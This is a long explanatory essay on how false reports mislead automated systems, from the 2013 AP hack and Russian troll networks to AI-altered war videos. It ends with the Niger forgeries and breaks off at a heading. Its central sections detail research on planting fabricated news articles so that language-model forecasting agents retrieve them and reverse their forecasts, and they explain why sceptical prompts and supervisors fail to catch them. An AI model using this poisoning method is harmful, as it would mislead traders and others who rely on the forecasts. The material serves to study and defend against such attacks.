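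In 2016 US prosecutors charged two alleged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported President Bashar al-Assad, with a conspiracy that included a hoax of this kind. The Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* alleges that the group used emails to trick people into giving up their passwords and then took over their organisations' accounts. The department did not name the AP, but the month and content of the tweet it described match those of the AP hoax.

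Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication, reported that investors picked up the false tweet almost immediately, as did companies that scanned Twitter for keywords. Automatic stop-loss orders, which sell a share when its price falls to a set level, then added to the selling, but they responded to falling prices rather than directly to the tweet. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* notes that trading firms keep their algorithms secret, which makes it hard to establish whether any program sold shares because of the tweet itself. The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again* also considered the role of automated trading unclear and put some of the blame on human traders.

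Evidence against the tweet appeared quickly. At 1:11 p.m. Dataminr, a company that searches Twitter for news, warned its clients that someone had probably hacked the AP's account, citing a tweet from a reporter who was in the White House basement at the time. By then the market had already fallen and begun to recover. The false tweet's wording was also suspicious, because it used "Barack Obama" and the AP normally writes "President Obama" or "Obama".

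Firms that sold such alerts disagreed about how they should have handled the tweet. The head of Eagle Intel, in Dublin, said the company would have forwarded it but marked it as a rumour. The head of Knowsis, in London, said he would never recommend trading on a single tweet. A client who waits for confirmation avoids losses from a hoax but reacts late if the report is true.

### The false tariff headline

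On 7 April 2025 a false headline spread from a small account on X to a major news agency in about ten minutes. That morning an interviewer on Fox News had asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether President Donald Trump would consider pausing new tariffs for 90 days. Hassett replied that the president would decide. On X this became a report that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

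The times below are New York time and come from NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025) and Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an account with about 1,100 followers and a paid verification badge, posts the headline |
| About 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an account with over 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, repeats it |
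| About 10:15 | An anchor on CNBC, a business television channel, reads it out and says that staff will look for the source |
| By 10:18 | CNBC puts it in an on-screen banner after an employee wrongly concludes that someone has confirmed it |
| 10:20 | The news agency Reuters publishes it and cites CNBC |

The S&P 500 rose more than 7% and then gave up nearly all of the gain when the White House denied the report, according to Fortune (2025). Dow Jones Market Data put the swing in market value at $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18.

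The ten-minute swing began three minutes before the earliest known post, which casts doubt on the idea that one post moved the market. The rumour may already have been circulating among traders. The owner of Hammer Capital told reporters that the information came from "trading desks" but would not elaborate. The swing also ended before Reuters published anything, so the agency's mistake cannot have caused it. CNBC said it had aired the claim while trying to keep up with the market. Rising prices may therefore have helped make the rumour look credible, and the broadcast may then have pushed prices higher.

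People made all the publishing decisions in this chain. Trading programs very likely took part in the swing, but NPR did not identify any that acted on the headline. No one has shown that the false headline was deliberate, and it could have started as a misreading of Hassett's answer. The claim still gained apparent support because dozens of other accounts with verification badges repeated it. A detector that counted each copy as a separate report would have overestimated the evidence.

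### Altered tweets and stock predictions

Outsiders can rarely see how a trading firm's software processes posts, but researchers can test published models. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three models that use tweets and numerical data to predict whether a share price will rise or fall. Their data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016.

The researchers took cases that a model had predicted correctly and added one quote tweet, which repeated a real tweet with a single word changed. In one example, the original tweet said that the mining company BHP expected details "to be filled in on Tuesday". Adding a copy with "exercised" in place of "filled" changed the model's prediction from a rise to a fall. The substitution added no false claim about BHP, so checking the facts in the post would not have exposed the attack.

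The table gives the share of attempts that changed the prediction. The last column shows the better result from two methods that searched for the most damaging word.

| Model | Random change | Searched change |
|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 19.7% |

Most attacks failed, and altering more tweets or words helped only slightly, but repeated errors could still be expensive. In a two-year simulation, an investor who started with $10,000 and followed Stocknet's predictions ended with about $4,300 under attack and about $7,500 otherwise. Because the strategy lost a quarter of the money even without an attack, a real investor might have abandoned it before the attack did all this damage.

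The search methods also required access to the models' internal workings, which an ordinary attacker would not have. Xie and colleagues left it to future research to study attacks that don't need this access. All three models were small neural networks that predate the current generation of language models, so these rates are not estimates for the systems traders use today.

### Networks of false witnesses

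Coordinated accounts can supply the volume of posts that a detector looks for. On 11 September 2014, people near Centerville, Louisiana, received false text messages about a toxic gas release at the Columbian Chemicals plant. The plant's owner, Birla Carbon, denied the story the same day in its *Statement on Hoax Regarding Toxic Gas Release* (2014). Meanwhile, dozens of Twitter accounts posing as ordinary Americans sent hundreds of posts about an explosion at the plant and circulated a doctored CNN web page and a video in which the Islamic State group supposedly claimed responsibility.

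The journalist Adrian Chen linked the hoax to the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that paid people to post under false identities. In NPR's *Russian Trolls Spread False Information On The Internet* (2015), he suggested the aim might have been to fabricate the kind of American disaster that Russian propagandists already liked to report.

The false posts entered at least one automated system. Recorded Future, which sells software that turns online material into structured reports of events and threats, later looked up what its system had collected about the plant. *#ColumbianChemicals Hoax* counted nearly 5,000 reported events from nearly 1,000 authors over two days. The company acknowledged that, at a glance, this looked like a real disaster. A rule requiring reports from many different accounts would not have kept the hoax out.

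A closer look at the data revealed oddities, such as the fact that no one had posted to the local sheriff. Recorded Future did not report that its software had issued an alert or that a customer had acted on one. The case therefore shows that false posts were turned into structured data, but not that they affected a decision.

Some operators also prepare their accounts long before using them. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) describes 37 X accounts created in 2023, almost all of which posted nothing until January 2025. A filter that rejects new accounts would have let them through. They were still identifiable because they posted at the same hours through the same uncommon software, and used stolen profile pictures and identical strings of hashtags.

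Language models could remove some of these clues. One woman told Chen that she worked from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. at the Internet Research Agency and had to write a quota of posts under several identities. A language model could fill such a quota in minutes and word each post differently, so a search for repeated text would find fewer matches. Using a language model would not by itself hide the shared posting hours or the long silence.

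During the 2026 war in Iran, the Iranian state used inauthentic accounts to spread favourable messages and released AI-generated images through its own channels in the same campaign, as Tuquero (2026) reported for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. This does not establish that language models wrote the accounts' posts.

### Impostor investigators, old footage and staged flags

An account can gain trust by claiming to be an open-source investigator. After Iran fired drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, self-described investigators shared a video of lights crossing the night sky as footage of the attack. The video was months old, according to Space Daily's *Digital 'sleuths' fuel misinformation after Iran strikes*. Similar impostors appeared in the war of 2026. In an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst in Israel, said that real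 investigators had used public satellite images to get around censorship in countries such as Iran, and that disinformation agents were now exploiting this work.

Hagin also told PolitiFact (2026) that he had seen accounts change identity with each new crisis. This could mislead software that judges an account by its age or follower count, because a renamed account can keep both. The reports describe people who believed and shared the material, but do not identify an automated system that raised an alert because of it.

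Old footage is a particular problem soon after a real event. The European Broadcasting Union's *Fact-Check Dispatch* estimates that journalists have about 30 minutes to find genuine eyewitness videos before old and unrelated ones swamp them. A detector that counts posts would still correctly detect an event, but the old videos could make the event look larger than it was or shift its estimated location.

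According to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026), misinformation early in the war between Israel and Hamas relied more on real footage with false captions, while AI-generated content surged in 2026. The Journal's *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (2026) reported that accounts associated with the Iranian government shared an AI-generated video that seemed to show a tower block on fire in Bahrain. Iranian missiles had hit other buildings in Bahrain, so the false video was consistent with true reports. Fact-checkers can't expose a newly generated video by finding an earlier copy, as they can with recycled footage, because no earlier copy exists.

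From at least September 2025, Russian soldiers in Ukraine slipped into places Russia did not control and raised flags on camera to mislead people who map the war, who use such footage to work out who holds a settlement. Since June 2026, Russian sources have instead used AI to insert the soldiers and flags into real video. The Institute for the Study of War had counted at least 35 suspected examples by 30 August (*Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, 2026). Commercial detection software rated at least 10 of them as AI-altered with high confidence.

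These videos often show the claimed settlement, so matching the landscape to a map does not expose them. Analysts have to look for visual flaws in the soldiers and flags, such as a flag that melts into a roof. Some units may have been trying to convince their superiors that they had met a deadline. One Russian source claimed that a general had dismissed a regiment's commander after the regiment published an altered video.

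ISW judged that Ukraine still held most of the claimed settlements at the end of August, so its analysts had not accepted the videos as proof. But the Myrnohrad bet shows that if mappers did accept a video of a staged flag, software that relies on their map could act on the mistake.

### The bridge at Lancaster

A real event can also make a false report more believable. On 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook north-west England. Social media users then shared a picture that seemed to show the partial collapse of Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, learned of the picture at about 12.30 a.m. and stopped trains over the bridge, according to Luck's *Fake AI-generated image of damaged bridge causes rail disruption*. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reported that inspections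 took about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services. The bridge was undamaged, and the picture was probably AI-generated.

The official account describes decisions by staff and does not mention an algorithm. In a written answer to Parliament, the Department for Transport's *Railways* (2025), the rail minister Lord Hendy said Network Rail treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Under its procedures, staff can slow or stop trains and send inspectors while they check cameras, drivers' reports and sensors on the structure.

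A detector like Toretter could have correctly detected this earthquake without showing whether the bridge was damaged. Stopping the trains was sensible because a 90-minute delay is much less harmful than sending a train onto a broken bridge. But this caution also means that one false picture can disrupt a railway even if nobody fully believes it. Faster checks would shorten the stoppage, but staff would still have to hold the trains until the checks were finished.

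## What fabricated news does to forecasts by language models

A language model that forecasts from news articles can check a doubtful report only by searching for more text, whereas Network Rail could send an inspector when it doubted the picture of the bridge at Lancaster. Two research groups have tested how such models respond when some of the text is invented. Their attackers could publish articles but had no access to the forecasting system, and one false article was often enough to reverse a forecast. The share of runs in which the systems found the article by themselves varied much more, from about 2% to 98%.

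### How the forecasters search and decide

The forecasting systems that Lu and Zhang attacked search the news once per question and base all five of their forecasts on the same summaries. Taking the median smooths out random differences among the forecasts, but a false article that passes the relevance rating can affect all five.

The leading systems search much more. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that works in five steps:

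1. Ten agents, which are separate runs of a language model, research the question independently. Each agent chooses its own searches and can base the next query on what the last one returned.
2. Each agent produces a probability and a written explanation.
3. A supervisor, which is another run of a language model, compares the ten explanations and searches for facts that could settle any disagreements.
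4. The system reports the average of the ten forecasts, unless the supervisor has high confidence in a different figure.
5. A formula moves the result away from 0.5, because language models tend to produce overly cautious probabilities.

The last step can make a poisoned forecast worse. It turns a probability of 0.70 into about 0.81, so if the event does not happen, the squared error rises from 0.49 to 0.66.

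According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the AI company xAI uses a simpler method. Its Grok model, which has access to web search and posts on X, makes eight forecasts, and the system averages them.

Turning off search would block this route for fabricated news, but it would also make the forecasts much worse. On 64 prediction-market questions, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems may now match superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records, though the human predictions in the comparison date from 2024. ForecastBench is a public test of forecasting systems, and its organisers published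 the comparison.

### What one, five and ten false articles did

Lu and Zhang took 500 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from ForecastBench. Their archive held 17.4 million English-language articles from Common Crawl's news collection. For each question, the forecaster could search only the articles that Common Crawl had copied in the 60 days before the forecast date, so it could not read about the outcome. Lu and Zhang did not rely on the articles' own dates because these ran from 1995 to 2029.

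The researchers used a small language model to write the false articles, then added them to a private copy of the archive. They tested three forecasters built on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Two used the same Qwen model, one with standard instructions and the other with instructions to stay close to base rates (how often such events usually happen) and to treat single-source reports sceptically. The third used Hermes, a model from a different family.

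The main measure is the reversal rate, the share of forecasts opposing the attacker that move to the attacker's side. The table shows the results for the standard Qwen forecaster when the false articles supported "yes".

| False articles per question | Reversal rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 89% |

Some forecasts would have changed anyway, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. When Lu and Zhang ran this forecaster twice without an attack, 12% of its forecasts crossed 0.5, which is the noise floor. Five articles that covered both sides of a question also moved 30% of the "no" forecasts to "yes", so the slant of the false articles accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points in the five-article test. They ran this control only with five articles, so the 56% figure has no exact comparison.

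The "neutral" articles were not entirely neutral. One of them, about Tether, a company that issues a digital currency, described official investigations and a reserve shortfall of nearly $1 billion. Subtracting the effect of such articles may therefore understate the effect of the slanted ones. With five slanted articles, the forecast probability that Tether would become insolvent in 2025 rose from 0.15 to 0.95. Tether stayed solvent, so the squared error rose from 0.02 to 0.90.

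These forecasters were poor even without an attack. Only 15% of the questions resolved "yes", so answering 15% every time would have earned a Brier score of 0.127. The best of the three forecasters scored 0.184, and the standard Qwen version scored 0.250, no better than answering 50% every time. Searching the news had made that version worse, because its probabilities tended to rise with the number of articles it read. Since it overreacted to genuine news, its response to false news is weak evidence of how a good forecaster would respond.

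Other systems also overreact. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that genuine recent news sometimes made language models' forecasts less accurate, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours and to the latest reports.

The sceptical instructions did not protect the second Qwen forecaster. Without an attack, it was more accurate than the standard version, but five false articles moved its probabilities by 0.22, compared with 0.18 for the standard version, after subtracting the effect of the neutral articles. Lu and Zhang attribute this to stricter selection. The forecaster kept at most five articles instead of ten, and on average 3.7 of those were false. It selected the false articles because the attacker had written them for that question. The model gave them an average relevance of 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for genuine articles.

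Publisher labels made almost no difference. The same five articles raised the average probability by 0.215 when they carried the names of major news agencies, by 0.212 with the names of obscure websites and by 0.214 with the names of the outlets that appeared most often in the archive. One reason may be that the forecasting step works from bullet points, and the instructions for writing them did not require the publisher's name, so the label may often have been lost before the model made its forecast. A system that passed the name to the forecasting step might behave differently.

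### What stronger models do with a false article

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested newer commercial models and measured separately how often a model follows a false article it has read and how often the system finds the article. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic data. The five models were Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 and the Flash versions of Gemini 3.7 and GLM-5.3. The prediction-market tests used all of them except Claude Sonnet 5.

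For the first measurement, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the five passages the model read. The reversal rate was 82% on the stock questions and 74% on the prediction-market questions, compared with noise floors of 17% and 5%. The rate was highest for politics, at 88%, and lowest for sports, at 51%. No model had a rate below 73% on either set of questions, so the effect Lu and Zhang found was not limited to small models.

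Two features of the stock experiment probably raised its 82% reversal rate. Zhang and Stadie discarded false articles that failed to move another language model in the intended direction, so the rate covers only articles that had already passed a test of persuasiveness. Many original forecasts were also close to zero, and a change from +0.2% to −0.2% counts as a reversal. But one false article still reversed 76% of the opposing forecasts that were large enough to act on. The rate was 74% for the prediction-market questions, where the researchers did not use the persuasiveness test to reject articles.

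To test whether any new article would have had this effect, they put a genuine one in the same position. It changed 22% of the decisions on stocks (up, down or too small to act on), while the false article changed 64%. On the prediction-market questions, the genuine article moved 17% of forecasts across 0.5 and the false one 52%. Adding an article therefore explains only about a third of the effect.

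The genuine articles used as a control were probably less relevant to the question, because the system had not retrieved them for it. A true report of an equally dramatic event might have moved the forecasts just as far. The comparison therefore shows that an article's content affects the forecasts, but not that models react differently to false reports than to true ones.

### How often the search finds the article

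For the second measurement, Zhang and Stadie added the false article to the archive and let each system search as usual. Systems that searched once and read five passages rarely found it. On the stock questions, four of the five search methods had an exposure of 2% to 4%. The fifth, a hybrid that matched both words and meaning, had an exposure of 15%.

The researchers also rebuilt the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system from their published descriptions. These found the article in about nine runs out of ten, and a simple calculation shows why. On the stock questions that all three systems answered, a single hybrid search found the article 17% of the time. If searches succeeded independently, the chance that at least one of n searches would find it is:

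1 − 0.83ⁿ

Twelve independent searches would have an 89% chance of finding the fabricated article at least once. The ten agents in the rebuilt AIA Forecaster can make up to 60 searches in total, and the eight runs of the Grok system can make 48. Real searches overlap, so they are not independent, but the agents word their queries differently, and at least one query is likely to match the article.

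Another test supports this explanation. When four false articles told the same story from different angles, the exposure of the single-search system rose from 25% to 59%, but it stayed at 25% when all four took the same angle. Variety in either the queries or the articles helps the search find the false story, and it also helps these systems find useful genuine news.

The table gives exposure first and then the reversal rate when each system did its own searching.

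| System | Stocks | Sports | Politics | Economic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 17% / 33% | 23% / 16% | 33% / 31% | 28% / 30% |
| AIA Forecaster, rebuilt | 88% / 33% | 88% / 22% | 98% / 63% | 89% / 46% |
| Grok system, rebuilt | 90% / 41% | 85% / 26% | 97% / 74% | 83% / 57% |

A reversal rate can be higher than the exposure because some forecasts change by chance. If E is the exposure, r the reversal rate when the model reads the article and f the noise floor, the overall rate should be:

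E × r + (1 − E) × f

For a single search on the stock questions, r was 76% and the noise floor f was 20%. The formula gives 0.17 × 0.76 + 0.83 × 0.20, or about 30%, close to the measured 33%. Because 20% of forecasts would have reversed anyway, the false article added only about 10 percentage points. On the politics questions, the noise floor was about 5%, so the article accounts for most of the 31% reversal rate.

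The AIA Forecaster had the same 33% reversal rate on stocks as the single search, but the fabricated article probably caused more of its reversals, because combining several forecasts reduces random changes. A simpler system that took the median of eight forecasts had a noise floor of 9%. The evidence of harm is clearest in politics, where the two rebuilt systems reversed 63% and 74% of opposing forecasts.

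In one example, the rebuilt Grok system forecast that Disney's share price would rise 1.4% over the next five days. Zhang and Stadie then added an invented report that the US Federal Trade Commission had fined Disney $2.5 billion. The system found the report and forecast a fall of 2.4% instead. Seven of its eight internal forecasts now pointed down, whereas seven had pointed up before. The researchers had set 1.5% as the smallest five-day move worth acting on, so a trader who followed the system would have gone from doing nothing to betting against Disney.

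A system that finds the fabricated article does not always change its forecast. The 88% exposure rate includes any run in which at least one of the AIA Forecaster's ten agents read the article, so the other agents may have missed it. Even when the researchers gave it to every agent, the reversal rate on stocks was 54%, compared with 80% for a single search with the same models. Most of this protection came from reading more, since the article was one of about 22 passages instead of one of five. Averaging the ten forecasts added little. With Grok 4.20 as the underlying model, there was almost no protection, and the AIA Forecaster reversed 96% of opposing forecasts.

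*AutoRedTrader* (2026) also found that a Bitcoin trading agent often retrieved false material without changing its decision. The agent retrieved the material in 69% of cases but changed its decision in only 27%. It retrieved material produced by another method even more often, but that material changed only 15% of decisions.

### Why the models accept invented events

A language model's training data doesn't cover later events, so the model has no stored facts to check a surprising report against. Zhang and Stadie showed four models 975 passages, one at a time, and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the false passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones. Genuine passages outnumbered false ones four to one, so about two-thirds of the flagged passages were genuine. A filter based on this test would discard a large part of the news that the forecaster needs.

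When given the hint that exactly one of five passages was false, the models identified the false one 94% of the time. A forecasting model in real use never gets this hint, because it isn't known whether an attack has taken place.

The forecasting instructions also did not require the models to check whether events had happened. The models had to weigh the evidence critically and produce a number. In the single-search system, they based the forecast on the invented event in 95% of their written explanations and questioned whether it was real in only 6%. These percentages are approximate because another language model classified the explanations and a researcher checked a sample.

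The AIA Forecaster's supervisor raised doubts more often but rarely changed the result. In 29% of attacked runs, its explanation noted that the report came from a single news agency or that the event did not appear in other coverage. When the researchers placed the article in front of every agent, the supervisor replaced the agents' average forecast in only 10 of 300 runs. When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast in the direction the false article supported. In all 11 cases, the supervisor's own searches had returned the article too.

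Loosening the rule that limits the supervisor might let it act on its doubts about a false article, but it could also make ordinary forecasts less accurate. Alur and colleagues found that when a language model read the ten forecasts and chose a final figure without further searching, it had a Brier score of 0.1168, worse than the 0.1140 of a plain average. A supervisor that searched for missing facts, and replaced the average only when its confidence was high, improved the score to 0.1125.

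### Two false articles that disagree

An attacker might want to make a forecast too uncertain to use. Zhang and Stadie tested this on 41 of the stock questions, using two invented articles that supported opposite directions. Without an attack, 68% of the forecasts were too small to act on. With the conflicting articles, the share fell to 31%, about the same as with one false article, although the researchers had expected the models to become more cautious.

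The direction of the forecast also became hard for the attacker to control. Only 44% of forecasts followed the first article when the second was present, compared with 86% when the first appeared alone. In one case, one article described an invented supply contract between Texas Instruments and Apple, and the other an invented government lawsuit against Texas Instruments. The model forecast a rise of 4.0% with the contract first and a fall of 6.5% with the lawsuit first. Order had only a modest effect across all the questions, so this example is unusually clear.

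About 83% of the models' explanations mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 expressed uncertainty about the direction. In the AIA Forecaster, agents made forecasts in opposite directions, which partly cancelled out in the average. Even so, only 61% of its forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 76% without an attack. An attacker who wanted to stop the system from producing usable forecasts would fail, but the person relying on it would get a confident forecast based on an invented event.

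### Why average accuracy can hide the harm

The operator of a poisoned forecaster might not see it making more mistakes. On the stock questions, Zhang and Stadie found almost no change in how often the forecaster predicted the right direction. The effect appeared only when they separated the cases in which the false article pointed the right way from the rest.

| Stock questions | Correct without an attack | Correct with a false article |
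|---|---|---|
| All | 48% | 52% |
| The article pointed the wrong way | 50% | 15% |
| The article pointed the right way | 46% | 86% |

The attacker chose which way to push the forecasts without knowing the outcome and was right about half the time, so the extra mistakes and extra successes cancelled out. A trader who followed the system would in effect have been betting in the direction the attacker chose.

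This result depends on the forecaster having little skill even without an attack, when its accuracy was 48%, about the same as a coin toss. A forecaster that was right 70% of the time would fall towards 50% if it followed an attacker who guessed at random, and its operator could notice the drop. Lu and Zhang found such a drop in performance when five false articles opposed the original forecast on each question. The Brier score of the Qwen forecaster with sceptical instructions worsened from 0.184 to 0.372.

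False articles can also improve the score. Because 85% of Lu and Zhang's questions resolved "no", articles that always supported "no" improved the same forecaster's score slightly, from 0.184 to 0.177. The operator would see better results even though the forecasts were based on invented events.

A real attacker may care about only one question. If the Tether forecast were the only poisoned one among a thousand, the jump in its squared error from 0.02 to 0.90 would raise the system's average by less than 0.001, but the poisoned forecast would still harm whoever acted on it.

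### From the experiments to working systems

Both papers are preprints, so independent reviewers may not have checked them. The exposure figures are the least certain part of the evidence. Zhang and Stadie gave the rebuilt systems fixed archives of about 3,000 to 4,500 passages, each covering two weeks of news. The AIA Forecaster's agents could read up to 300 passages per question, about a tenth of the smallest archive. A commercial search engine covers far more pages and ranks them differently, so it might rank a new article from an unknown site low in its results.

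Even a large archive may not keep false articles out of the search results. Lu and Zhang's search covered 17.4 million articles and still returned 84% of the false ones, although its task was easier because it kept 20 results instead of five. To avoid spreading false news, neither group published its articles on the web. Lu and Zhang expect that delays and gaps in web crawling would force a real attacker to publish more articles.

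The rebuilt systems also lacked some of the originals' sources. Bridgewater's forecaster searches an in-house collection of high-quality news, which could make it less likely to find a false article. The original Grok system can read posts on X, where false posts might mislead it further or genuine posts might contradict the article.

False articles reversed 30-day forecasts less often than seven-day ones. On 37 companies' shares, a false article reversed 72% of the single-search system's seven-day forecasts and 54% of its 30-day forecasts. The rate fell from 53% to 38% for the AIA Forecaster and from 95% to 39% for the Grok system. The samples are small, so the exact differences are uncertain. Changing short-term forecasts could still be enough for a trader who plans to sell within days.

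Some existing systems have checks that neither paper tested. The company Cassi, for example, compares its forecast with the market price and asks a language model to review any large difference, according to Bastani and colleagues. This could expose a forecast that moved when the market price did not, but it would help less if traders also believed the false story. Researchers have also tried filtering the articles, accepting only approved publishers, and forecasting from separate parts of an archive, with mixed results.

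Both papers found that one false article can reverse many forecasts. They used different models and questions, so neither exactly replicates the other, and there appear to be no independent replications yet. Lu and Zhang told the maintainers of the open forecasting software about their findings. Bridgewater and xAI do not seem to have replied publicly to the attack on their designs. However, Bradly Stadie, a co-author of the attack paper, is also a joint first author of the AIA Forecaster report, so one of the system's critics helped create it.

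There are also no known cases of a planted article changing a language model's forecast outside an experiment. The nearest examples that Zhang and Stadie cite are two financial hoaxes that predate these forecasters. In 2015 a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon, filed through the US financial regulator's online system, raised Avon's share price by 20%. In 2021 a false press release about a partnership between Walmart and the digital currency Litecoin raised Litecoin's price by about 30% before Walmart denied it. Zhang and Stadie do not say how much of the buying came from people and how much from trading programs.

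## How false reports gain weight when sources are combined

An analyst who doubts a report usually looks for a second one. Fusion does this by calculation, combining reports from several sources into one estimate. But a second report helps only if it has a separate origin, and a false story often reaches a system by several routes.

### Three reports and three copies

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to change a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds, which are the chance that something happened divided by the chance that it did not:

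new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A report's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if the event is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is not. Suppose an explosion has a prior probability of 1%, so the odds are 1 to 99. One kind of source reports half of all real explosions and wrongly reports an explosion in 5% of the cases where none happened. Its reports have a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10.

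- **One report** changes the odds to 10 to 99. The probability is 10 / (10 + 99), or about 9%.
- **Three independent reports** multiply the odds by ten three times, to 1,000 to 99, which is about 91%.
- **Three copies of one report** should leave the odds at 10 to 99, or 9%.

Reports are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the explosion happened, seeing one report doesn't change the probability of another. If they are not independent, the likelihood ratio of the second report has to be calculated given the first. For example, once the first report is published, a website that reprints everything will carry the story whether or not the explosion happened. The probability of the copy is 1 in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds no evidence.

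A copy adds some evidence if the copier checks the story. If a second website rejected half of the false stories and none of the true ones, its copy would have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.5 = 2 and would raise the probability from 9% to about 17%. A second independent report would raise it to 50%.

### When some of the reports are forged

Now suppose that a forger supplies a report in 20% of the cases where the source would otherwise have published nothing. The probability of seeing a report becomes:

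- if the explosion is real: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60
- if it is not: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24

The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 0.60 / 0.24 = 2.5, and one report now raises the probability from 1% to only 2.5%. The ratio falls mainly because of the second line, where the forger has made false reports almost five times as common. Even occasional forgery matters because false reports were rare before. The last column of the table assumes that the forger decides separately for each source whether to forge a report.

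| Share of silent cases that the forger fills | Likelihood ratio | Probability after one report | Probability after three reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 1% | 8.5 | 8% | 86% |
| 5% | 5.4 | 5% | 61% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 2.5% | 14% |

A single campaign that plants the same story in all three sources is worse. If one forger does this in 20% of cases, the probability of seeing three reports is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5³ = 0.3 when an explosion happened and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05³ = 0.2001 when it did not. The ratio is about 1.5, so three matching reports are weaker evidence than one report considered alone. This is because honest sources each miss half of all explosions and seldom all report the same one, so a complete set of reports is often the forger's work. A program that still used the original figures would calculate a 91% probability of an explosion when the correct answer was 1.5%.

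Nobody knows the forging rate in practice, and assuming a high rate also makes a system more likely to miss real events. A system set to assume forgery in 20% of cases would give a real explosion with three genuine reports a probability of 14%, and would probably ignore it.

### The Niger papers

Intelligence analysts use the term "circular reporting" for a single claim that arrives by several routes and so seems to confirm itself. Circular reporting affected the case for invading Iraq in 2003, after someone forged papers describing a sale of uranium by Niger to Saddam Hussein's government. People made all the judgements about these reports without using an algorithm.

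The CIA first reported on 15 October 2001 that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. A second report, on 5 February 2002, added details and what was supposed to be the "verbatim text" of the agreement. Both reports relied on one foreign intelligence service, widely reported to be Italy's. The CIA eventually concluded that this service had based its reports on the forged papers.

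In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the papers to the US embassy in Rome. They matched the earlier reports but could not confirm them, because the reports came from the papers. The papers were useful because analysts could now examine them. According to the US Senate Intelligence Committee's *Niger Conclusions*, published in 2004, CIA analysts should have tried to get copies immediately. They did not, and continued to report that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency overlooked obvious problems even after they had the papers and a State Department analyst had warned them. One paper mentioned a meeting on Wednesday 7 July 2000, although that date was a Friday.

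The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, recognised the documents as forgeries soon after it received them. Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the reports of a deal were based on these documents (Carnegie Endowment, 2004).

The CIA had also made an independent check, but the result was inconclusive. In February 2002 it sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no uranium contract, but also that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. Most analysts thought this made the original reports more credible, while those at the State Department thought it supported their view that Niger was unlikely to sell, according to the *Niger Conclusions*. Evidence that fits both explanations about equally well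 has a likelihood ratio near 1, so Wilson's findings should have changed neither group's view much.

Britain seemed to provide another source. In September 2002 its government published a dossier saying that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa, and President George W. Bush cited the British claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003. Whether this was independent evidence is still disputed. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, part of the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, records that the intelligence service SIS claimed to have two independent sources. The Foreign Office said that the claim rested on evidence that was separate from the forgeries and that Britain had not shared with the CIA. The Butler Review, an earlier British inquiry, found credible intelligence that Iraq had tried to buy uranium ore from Niger in 1999.

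New Statesman later reported that the British intelligence had also come from Italy. That would weaken the claim that it was independent, although two reports from the same country can still have different origins. The CIA could not have determined whether the British evidence was independent without seeing it. The Niger case is therefore a clear example of circular reporting within American intelligence, but it does not prove that the British claim was circular too.

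The combined assessment also made disagreement harder to see. In the US intelligence estimate of October 2002, the State Department's intelligence bureau called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious", but its dissent ended up by accident in a section on aluminium tubes. The CIA recalled the foreign intelligence service's reports in April 2003. By the time of the Senate inquiry in July 2004, the agencies had still not published a correction to the estimate, so readers could have kept using the withdrawn claim.

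### From SalamPix to German newsrooms

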